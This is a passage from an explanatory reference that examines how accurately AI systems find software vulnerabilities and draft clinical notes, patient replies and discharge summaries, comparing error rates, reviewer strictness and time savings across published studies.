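Reporters can take back some of this work. Stenberg asks for an opening paragraph written by a person, a *reproducer* (a script that makes the problem occur), and a proposed fix. If the reporter leaves out the reproducer, a maintainer has to write one. Building one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but with AI it takes a prompt or two. The opening paragraph also tests whether the reporter understands the flaw.

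Few projects can expect the volume of vulnerability reports to fall. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites a count of 88,601 vulnerabilities published across all software by 29 October 2026, 125% more than by the same date in 2025.

### Checking before reporting

Some organizations now check AI findings themselves before passing them on. Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, does much of this automatically. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes its stages:

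1. The system indexes the code and maps where an attacker might get in.
2. "Auditor" agents search the code and propose candidate flaws.
3. Other agents argue for and against each candidate.
4. The system merges candidates that describe the same flaw.
5. Where the type of flaw allows it, the system builds an input that should trigger the problem and runs it.

The last stage comes closest to the automatic proof checking used in mathematics, because it tests the code instead of relying on an argument about it. A crash proves that the code has a defect, but the result is less conclusive than a checked proof because people may still disagree about whether the defect matters for security, as they did over most of curl's November batch.

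Microsoft tested MDASH on a sample device driver containing 21 planted vulnerabilities. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models couldn't have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 and raised no false positives in that run. The result is excellent, but the test was small. A system whose findings on such code were false 13% of the time would still get 21 right in a row about one time in twenty.

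The bigger difficulty is the base rate, because a driver with 21 planted flaws has far more flaws for its size than mature production code does. Engineers using MDASH found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication code, but Microsoft gives no false-positive rate for that work, so the planted test's false-positive rate of zero can't be compared with one from production code.

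Microsoft has a good reason to keep that rate low. When it scans Windows, its own engineers have to deal with the results, and the company observes that noise from a tool becomes "everyone's problem". Microsoft (2026) later described how validated findings appear as alerts in the software its teams already use. The Apache Software Foundation is in a similar position when it scans its own code, because it can't leave the false findings for outsiders to sort out. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), its own security and tooling teams scanned 230 of its repositories with Mythos 5 over three days in August 2026.

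*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot, made public in November 2026, in which GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, checked AI findings on behalf of six open-source projects. They turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports. According to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes. The manual checks took about two days per project on average.

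Twelve days of checking for six projects is a small effort, even if all seven researchers worked on every project, for a total of 84 person-days. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six, said reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, the maintainers would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours just to read 2,000 unfiltered findings, compared with 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports.

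By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported flaws and included 14 of the fixes in releases. This puts the pilot's precision at 56% or higher, since maintainers presumably fix only the flaws they accept as real. The other 44 may also be real and still waiting to be fixed. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six projects, said that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and fixing depends on the maintainers' limited time. Outside checking can't remove that work, although a good suggested fix reduces it.

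### Anthropic's true-positive rate

The largest set of published figures comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos so they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 2026, the model had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

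Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then assessed 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

Outside experts accepted nine in ten findings, while curl's maintainers accepted one in nine as a vulnerability, partly because they reviewed different findings. The security firms looked only at flaws that the model had rated as serious, whereas it had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low severity. The reviewers also had different roles. A security firm can reproduce a flaw, but the maintainers know what their software is meant to guarantee and decide what to treat as a vulnerability.

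The definition of a true positive is also generous. The glossary of Anthropic's public dashboard, updated in November (Anthropic, 2026), defines the true-positive rate as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, "including duplicates and 'won't fix' findings". A report of a flaw that somebody else reported last week therefore counts as a success, though the maintainer gains nothing from it. This definition makes sense for judging whether the model understands code, but the resulting rate is too high as a forecast of how many reports a maintainer will find useful. The November update also lowered the total number of findings reported to maintainers, mainly because Anthropic had discovered that many duplicated its other findings.

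In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked the claims against Anthropic's public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, and so doubted the true-positive rate, which Anthropic by then put at 91.4%. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it duplicates a known issue or when somebody edits its details, and an unfixed flaw may still be real.

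Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The security firms had also lowered the ratings of many findings. Maintainers with too many reports use severity to decide what to read first, so if nearly every report is marked urgent, the label no longer helps them, and a flaw like the one in curl's October release may wait behind less serious ones.

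Anthropic and the firms do the first round of checking. They reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. The maintainers then have to design the repair, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, of which 75 had been patched. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that so few had been fixed and criticized the company for withholding details. Anthropic said the count was low because the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws in private had barely begun, maintainers were overloaded, and the company was probably undercounting patches.

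A flaw also stays open while a report is being carefully checked. In May another 827 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities were waiting for Anthropic to disclose them. Garrity later found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report reached them. Someone else had evidently found those first, and that person could have been an attacker. Perhaps for this reason, some maintainers asked for raw findings, and Anthropic had sent out 1,129 without further assessment. Those maintainers chose to do the checking themselves, but most recipients of AI-written reports did not.

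### The flaws that scanners miss

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a large program contains, so nobody can calculate a scanner's recall on it. Evaluators can only check whether the scanner finds flaws they already know about.

Microsoft did this by running MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. The system found 96% of the 28 vulnerabilities that the company had confirmed in one component over five years, and all seven in the other. Microsoft warns that these results don't predict how many future flaws the system will find. The company also built the system's agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, so historical cases may be easier for them than new ones. The tests also leave out the flaws that matter most here, which are those nobody has found yet.

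Filtering can also cause omissions. Microsoft attributes part of the 96% to an add-on that can build test files for that component. It says that candidates without proof end up on a backlog of findings awaiting review. In a component without such an add-on, more real flaws could presumably end up there. In the pilot with GitHub, the filter cut thousands of findings to 99, but that drop doesn't show how many of the rejected findings were real flaws. Re-examining a random sample of them would give an estimate.

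curl offers a glimpse of what a single scan can miss. The Mythos document from May reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, a common and often serious type, and listed the code for HTTP/2 among the areas covered. The high-severity flaw that OSS Scanner found by September was a memory-safety vulnerability in exactly that code. Unless the mistake was introduced in between, the first scan had overlooked it. Stenberg certainly didn't take the short list as a clean bill of health, since new reports of suspected flaws were arriving while he was still drafting his post about it.

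Maintainers hate duplicate reports, but duplicates are another clue to how many flaws remain undiscovered. If two scanners working independently keep reporting the same flaws, there are probably few left that either could find, whereas lists that barely overlap suggest that many remain. But scanners built on similar models are likely to miss similar flaws, so a large overlap can make code look safer than it is.

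## AI-written clinical notes

Omissions are easier to count in clinical notes than in software scans, because an auditor can check the note against a recording of everything said in the consultation. Several teams have counted both omissions and fabrications in AI-written notes this way. Their figures differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how they counted.

### From the consultation to the note

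An *ambient scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type or dictate. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes how it works:

1. A phone, tablet or laptop picks up the sound in the room.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript and may label who is speaking.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a note in the required format.
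4. The clinician reviews the draft, edits it and signs it.

Each step uses only the previous step's output, so errors carry forward. A swelling that the doctor sees but doesn't describe aloud never reaches the transcript. If the software mixes up the speakers, the doctor's question about chest pain can become a complaint from the patient. The language model then leaves out much of the conversation to keep the note short enough to be useful, and it can leave out details the note needs.

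Some omissions occur because an AI scribe has only audio to work from. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that also used a camera, in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe left out 10 of 2,160 data points and got another 36 wrong. Adding the camera removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone, presumably because patients often show a medicine box instead of reading out the label.

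A missing fact can do more harm in a clinical note than in most summaries because later readers may take its absence as a negative finding. Suppose a patient says that penicillin gives her a rash, and the AI scribe leaves this out. Six months later, another doctor checks the record before prescribing an antibiotic and sees no allergy. The record would look the same if the patient had no allergies or if nobody had asked, and a busy doctor may well assume that she has none. Similarly, if a note on chest pain doesn't mention breathlessness, a reader may conclude that the patient wasn't breathless.

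Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played simulated consultations to five AI scribes in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*. Two scribes omitted an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported. The scribe with a camera recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". This alteration is worse than an omission because a blank might at least prompt someone to ask.

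### The August 2026 census

*One note in three* gives the most detailed count so far. The team ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of UK primary care with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two notes for each consultation, in different formats, bringing the total to 565 notes.

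AI models did the counting:

1. Claude Opus 5 made twelve passes over every note. Eleven each looked for one kind of error and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated how important each candidate was, and 5,898 went on to review.
3. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject the candidate if they could defend doing so.
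4. A third model settled disagreements. In the end, 618 findings survived.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0–35.6%) had at least one of these verified findings. This share is more meaningful than the number of findings, because several passes could report the same mistake. The team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, though a different way of matching duplicates gives 352 to 529.

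During one telephone consultation, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Two of the three AI scribes made this kind of error across ten consultations, recording patients' reports as doctors' observations. The description may be accurate, but a later doctor will trust an observed rash more than one that a patient described over the phone.

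The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication and included every kind of error. One note omitted the patient's allergy information even though the doctor had asked, the patient had answered, and the doctor then prescribed a drug. Another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so this fabrication could lead someone to withhold a treatment the patient needs.

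The second-largest group was invented names and sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In these cases, the scribes invented a detail when they could have marked it as unknown. Marking it would have taken a few seconds of the doctor's time.

Connecting a scribe to patient records would prevent many of these identity errors. The census gave the scribes no records, so the team recalculated the rate without invented identities or calendar dates that the scribes had worked out from words like "yesterday". This removed 137 findings, but 140 of the 177 notes with errors had at least one of another kind, so the share of notes with at least one error fell by only 6.5 percentage points, to 24.8% (20.8–29.0%). The rate for a connected scribe could differ, because a record might prevent other errors as well, and nobody tested what the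 scribes do when the record and the conversation disagree.

The rates for the three scribes were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but the team warns against ranking them. The best-scoring scribe received transcripts while the other two worked from audio, and the order of those two reverses when identity and date errors are removed.

Clinicians checked a small sample of the findings. The lead author, a physician, upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12. These were mixed with 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the AI review rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged. The clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, so the sample doesn't show which explanation is right.

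### The same notes under different reviewers

The team then tested how much its result depended on the review step. It had Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. Originally, the model had to reject a candidate whenever it was uncertain. Now it had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

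| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of verified errors by 8.5, although the scribes and their notes were the same. The headline error rate also depended on the choice of reviewing model. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone would have flagged errors in more than half the notes.

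A reviewer of candidate errors raises few false alarms under the strict instruction but rejects many real errors, while the lenient instruction does the opposite. Neither count is the true error rate, and which is more useful depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to withdraw a scribe might prefer the strict count, since its findings are hard to dispute. A hospital that wants to know how much editing its doctors face should look at the lenient count, which was 8.9 findings per note, including some duplicates.

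Comparing products under a single standard doesn't fully solve the problem. Under the strict review, the share of candidates verified was about 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient review, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes swapped ranks.

The measured rate of fabrication also depends on how fabrication is defined. *One note in three* cites a study by a vendor's research group (Vachhani and colleagues, 2026) in which relabelling clinically reasonable inferences as supported by the conversation cut the share of content flagged in the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. If a patient describes a classic migraine and the note contains the word "migraine", auditors may disagree about whether that is a sensible summary or a diagnosis that nobody made.

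NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but it sets no standard for calculating the rate. If a supplier reported only a percentage, a buyer could not tell whether a low rate meant that the scribe was accurate or that the reviewer was lenient.

### Why the share of omissions varies so much

Omissions made up 23.1% of the census's findings, whereas in earlier audits they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Another 29.3% of the census's findings were fabrications, and 33.5% were "wrong output", which roughly corresponds to alterations. Most of the rest was misplaced text.

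Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents and researchers act out 11 real consultations in front of two commercial scribes. The residents found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 drafts. Omissions were 83% of the errors for one scribe and 54% for the other. Anderson and colleagues used checklists of key facts to grade notes on 14 simulated consultations. Of these facts, 26.3% were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The highest share of omissions, 86.3%, comes from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), which tested a general chatbot on transcripts.

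Anderson and colleagues reused the consultations and checklists from that chatbot study, so their results aren't independent evidence that omissions are the most common error. A checklist also makes omissions easy to count, because each listed fact missing from the note is an omission. No checklist can cover everything a scribe might invent, so reviewers have to notice fabrications for themselves.

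The census, by contrast, searched hard for omissions. The pass devoted to them produced 1,284 candidates, but reviewers accepted only 6.1% of those, compared with 24.6% of candidates from the fabrication pass. Reviewers can check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement, so a reviewer instructed to find a defence of the omission can usually find one.

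The share of errors that are omissions can depend heavily on which possible errors a reviewer accepts. In a hypothetical set of notes with 200 possible omissions and 50 possible fabrications, a reviewer who accepts 80% of each as errors reports 160 omissions and 40 fabrications, so omissions are 80% of the errors. A reviewer who accepts 6% of the omissions and 25% of the fabrications reports about 12 of each, so omissions are about half.

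If the census had accepted omissions at the same rate as fabrications, its omission pass would have produced about 315 findings instead of 78. Omissions would then have made up about 44% of the total. That share is much closer to those in the earlier audits but still below all of them.

Some of the remaining gap may come from different rules about where a fact must appear. The census counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. GPT-5.5 examined 40 of the rejected omissions for the team and attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule. Other auditors check one section at a time, so they would count an allergy listed under "history" but not under "allergies" as an omission. A doctor who looks only at the allergy list would miss that allergy. The figure of 10 in 40 is uncertain, though, because a pilot with 15 rejected omissions found no such cases.

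Products evidently have different error profiles, so the instruments don't explain everything. The two scribes in the study by Biro and colleagues differed by 29 percentage points when the same reviewers assessed them. In the census, only one of the three scribes regularly dropped the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient, and it did so in both of its note formats.

One earlier study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), like the census, measured the share of notes with at least one omission. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated drafts from their own clinics and reported omissions in 18% of 356 notes, compared with 15.4% in the census. Both figures are probably low, because the census's reviewers were strict and a physician who has forgotten a detail can't report that the draft left it out. The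 close match may therefore be partly luck.

General ratings of quality can hide omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found deleted words or omissions with all six scribes it compared, yet rated the notes from three "excellent" and from the other three "good". Bednarczyk (2026), in *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 studies of clinical summaries. Half of them analyzed errors, using widely varying definitions and methods, and only one formally assessed the risk to patients.

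### Rates per sentence

The largest set of human judgements on AI-written notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 consultations, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes. Two of them checked whether the transcript supported each sentence in the note, and whether the note had left out relevant content from each sentence in the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

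| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as fabrications, although the omission rate, 3.45%, was only a little over twice the fabrication rate. This is because the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences and the fabrication rate is a share of note sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. Omissions were 90% of all the errors, a higher share than in any of the earlier audits.

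Of the sentences in these notes, 1.47% contained a fabrication, so precision per sentence was about 98.5%. The omission rate doesn't give recall, because it is a share of all 49,590 transcript sentences, including greetings, repetition and small talk that no good note would contain. If only a third of those sentences held something worth recording, the scribe would have left out about 10% of the relevant ones. Even the counts of omissions and fabrications per note aren't perfectly comparable, since a patient may spread one fact over several sentences while a terse note may fit several facts into one.

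Fabrications were 2.6 times as likely as omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they still accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors. Fabrications were also more likely to be serious in the ratings from Taylor and colleagues, where physicians judged 9 of 41 fabrications a serious risk to the patient if uncorrected, compared with 7 of 64 omissions. But those totals are nearly equal, so they don't support the finding that omissions account for most major errors.

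If the chance that an error is major is a fair measure of its harm, a fabrication is 2.6 times as harmful as an omission (C_F = 2.6, C_O = 1). The inclusion rule then gives a threshold of 0.72, which favours a cautious scribe. But if the doctor catches 90% of fabrications and only 10% of omissions, the threshold falls to about 0.22, ignoring the time spent checking. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on which errors doctors catch in drafts, and it also varies by item. A possible drug allergy belongs in the note at a much lower probability than the name of the patient's dog, preferably marked as uncertain.

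The averages also combine prompts with very different error counts. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions, up from 4 and 24 with an earlier prompt. Another revision instructed the model to include important negative findings, to state whether the patient had drug allergies, and to write "unknown" where the status of a problem was missing. It cut major fabrications from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10.

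A better prompt can therefore reduce both omissions and fabrications, whereas a new operating point on the same system would have reduced one and increased the other. However, the researchers developed many of their prompts on the same small set of consultations, so the improvements may be smaller on new ones.

### Notes that clinicians write themselves

An error rate for AI scribes is little help in deciding whether to use them unless we also know how often clinicians make the same errors. Clinicians' own notes are far from complete. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes by 11 clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with recordings of 49 visits. The notes usually left out some part of the visit. Only 31 accurately reflected the issues that patients had raised, and only 32 included a list of medicines.

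The census included no notes written by clinicians, so its 31.3% rate can't show whether AI scribes do better or worse than clinicians. Comparing it with a rate from another study wouldn't help, because these rates depend so much on the reviewer. A fair comparison needs the same reviewers to judge both kinds of note, ideally without knowing which is which.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and physician-written notes for 97 visits. Reviewers flagged fabrications in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians worked from recordings of patients they had never met, which may have made their notes less reliable than usual. The reviewers may also have counted reasonable inferences as fabrications. Both kinds of note went through the same review, so the gap of 11 percentage points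 is more informative than either rate. The AI-written notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.22 against 3.80 out of 5) and lower for accuracy (3.98 against 4.13).

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* also found, in 18 pairs of notes, that AI-written notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate than clinicians' notes. This is compatible with audits in which omissions are the AI scribes' most common error, because a scribe can leave out a lot and still leave out less than a doctor typing between appointments.

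Other comparisons had different results. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, notes written by clinicians had slightly more fabrications than the AI-written notes but fewer omissions. *One note in three* also cites a study by Reddy and colleagues (2026), in which 30 raters scored notes on five standard cases without knowing who or what had written them. Notes by people scored higher than those from 11 AI scribes on every measure, including thoroughness.

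Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts produced fewer errors than people do, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds. They cite an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note, and compare this with 1 major fabrication and 10 major omissions in 25 AI-written notes, or 0.4 major omissions per note. The same 25 notes also had 74 minor omissions. With these included, the AI-written notes averaged 3.4 omissions each, only slightly better than the human figure of four. The human notes also went through a different review.

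Some of these studies come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. All of the researchers on the paper by Asgari and colleagues worked for Tortus AI, and their experiments started from prompts in the company's product. Palm and colleagues evaluated Suki's scribe, and all of them disclosed ties to the company. This means two of the direct comparisons with clinicians come from companies that sell scribes, though Palm and colleagues' result on fabrications was unfavourable to Suki's product. The audits by Biro, Anderson and Taylor and their colleagues came from hospitals and universities. The census team works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. Composo has no scribe to promote, but it has a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that scribes need careful evaluation. It has published its prompts and all 618 findings, so others can rerun the count with a reviewer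 of their choice, at a cost of about $530 for a set of notes this size. It withheld the notes because of the scribes' terms of service.

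## Human review of drafted patient messages and court filings

A doctor who signs an AI-written note is the last person to check it before it enters the record. Doctors do the same for drafted replies to patients, and lawyers for drafted court filings. In the worked example at the start of this reference, the longer, less precise draft was better only because the reviewer was assumed to catch 90% of fabrications and 10% of omissions. Those rates were invented, and the few that researchers have measured look quite different.

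### What doctors caught in drafted replies

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online *patient portal*. An AI system can draft the reply, which the doctor then edits and sends. Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either factual mistakes or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether each doctor's edits removed them.

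In a study of AI-drafted patient messages, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts, according to a summary of the study, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The average doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Fox and colleagues, who collected the published figures on human reviewers, report that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

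The doctors caught factual errors and omissions at similar rates, which doesn't fit well with the argument that reviewers catch more fabrications because only fabrications appear on the page. But that argument is about what reviewers could check rather than what they do check when busy. The rates were similar because the doctors were bad at catching factual errors, not because they were good at catching omissions.

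Doctors also know roughly what a good reply should contain, so they can check the draft against that. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. Her doctor replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Nothing in the draft showed that this question was missing, but most doctors would think to ask it.

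The sample is too small to establish that doctors catch omissions and fabrications at equal rates. Twenty doctors each reviewed four faulty drafts, which gave them 80 chances to catch an error. If the drafts had split evenly between the two kinds of error, each rate would rest on 40 judgements, and the gap between the rates would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Omissions could therefore be noticeably harder or easier to catch than fabrications. A gap as wide as 90% against 10% is very unlikely, at least for messages like these.

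With catch rates of 30% for both kinds of error, the result of the worked example reverses. If an omission does five times as much harm as a fabrication, the cautious draft A now has a loss of 9.4 and the inclusive draft B a loss of 12.2. B would have the lower loss only if an omission did more than about 7.5 times as much harm, close to the threshold of seven without review. A reviewer who catches the same share of both kinds of error reduces the expected harm from each by the same proportion, so the threshold in the inclusion rule stays the same, apart from the effect of time spent checking. The case for letting a system include more doubtful items depends on reviewers being much better at deleting fabrications than at adding omitted items, which these doctors were not.

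### Trust in the draft

In a follow-up survey, 90% of the doctors who missed most of the errors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, according to PcMED Project. When people accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence, the usual term is *automation bias*.

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

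The wrong rating appeared next to the image that contradicted it, and interpreting such images is a radiologist's job. The experts still reached a wrong answer more than half the time, though not necessarily the one suggested.

Both experiments were simulations, and a doctor may take more care when a real patient will read the reply. Evidence from daily practice is self-reported by clinicians. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the output line by line, and 36 had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient.

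Users who trusted AI more tended to check less of its output (a rank correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but checking less could also preserve trust, because people who rarely check rarely find errors. The 70% figure is probably too high, since few professionals like to admit that they sign documents they haven't read closely.

### Discharge summaries on a hospital ward

Doctors in a pilot at Stanford had more information to check drafts against, because the drafts were about their own patients. A *discharge summary* tells a patient's other doctors what happened during a hospital stay. For ten weeks in 2025, a system called MedAgentBrief, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted these summaries from patients' notes. Each morning, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received the drafts by email. The results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026.

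Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports on a pilot covering 384 discharges, in which doctors used the AI text in 57% of cases. The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries, noting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even if left unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

That error was an omission. The draft correctly recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics as a precaution for an unrelated condition. A reader could have concluded that the infection still needed treating. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

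TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's finding that the drafts tended to leave out plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and sufficient emphasis on some details. The last is hardly an omission in the strict sense, since the details were there. According to the study, the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but this had to be true because the count included only omissions that the doctors noticed. The 25% figure is therefore probably too low, like the omission rate from Taylor and colleagues.

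The sample also leans towards good drafts. Doctors gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and on only 12 of the 165 they didn't. They may have ignored some drafts because they had no time to open them, but they may also have discarded the worst ones without comment.

Other doctors have also reported more omissions than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. They flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations, by the count in *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions in hospital summaries. One of the five hallucinations could have changed a patient's treatment, because the summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". But *OmitEHR* also cites an evaluation in which the two rates were close. Of the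 emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, an older model, 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

A draft can also include information the doctor would have left out, a benefit that counting the draft's errors doesn't measure. April Liang, one of the Stanford doctors, found the summaries most useful for long-stay patients she met shortly before they left. One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the admission but which the patient's regular doctor needed to know about.

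### Whether drafts save time

The Stanford doctors thought each draft saved them more than ten minutes. Logs from the hospital's record system showed a saving of three minutes at most, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their burnout scores still fell. Stanford's researchers suggest that correcting a draft feels like less effort than writing from scratch, even when it takes nearly as long.

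Studies of drafted replies to patients have found much the same. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital, who could start from the draft or from a blank page. The table gives median times, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| | Blank page | Draft, at least 10% matched | Draft, less than 10% matched |
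|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Reading before starting | 34 s | 53 s | 54 s |
| Writing | 88 s | 74 s | 100 s |
| Total | 157 s | 153 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who used the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading, so the total time was practically unchanged. For a third of all replies, the clinician started with a draft and then replaced almost all of it, which seems to be the slowest way to answer a message. Replies that used a draft were also longer (54 words against 34), which is a benefit only if patients want the extra words. The clinicians chose which messages to answer with a draft, so the messages in each column may also differ in difficulty.

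A larger study at NYU covered more than 55,000 messages. Clinicians started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, and those replies took a median of 331 seconds instead of 355, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Saving 24 seconds on a fifth of messages averages under five seconds per message, which is lost if clinicians spend more than about six seconds looking at each draft they don't use. The researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. For a message that takes 20 seconds to read, the draft would add 27 seconds.

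*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including two trials in working clinics. In one, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. In the other, times didn't change, but clinicians felt less burdened and less exhausted. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which is later and broader, also found inconsistent time savings and low uptake, although many clinicians felt a lighter load.

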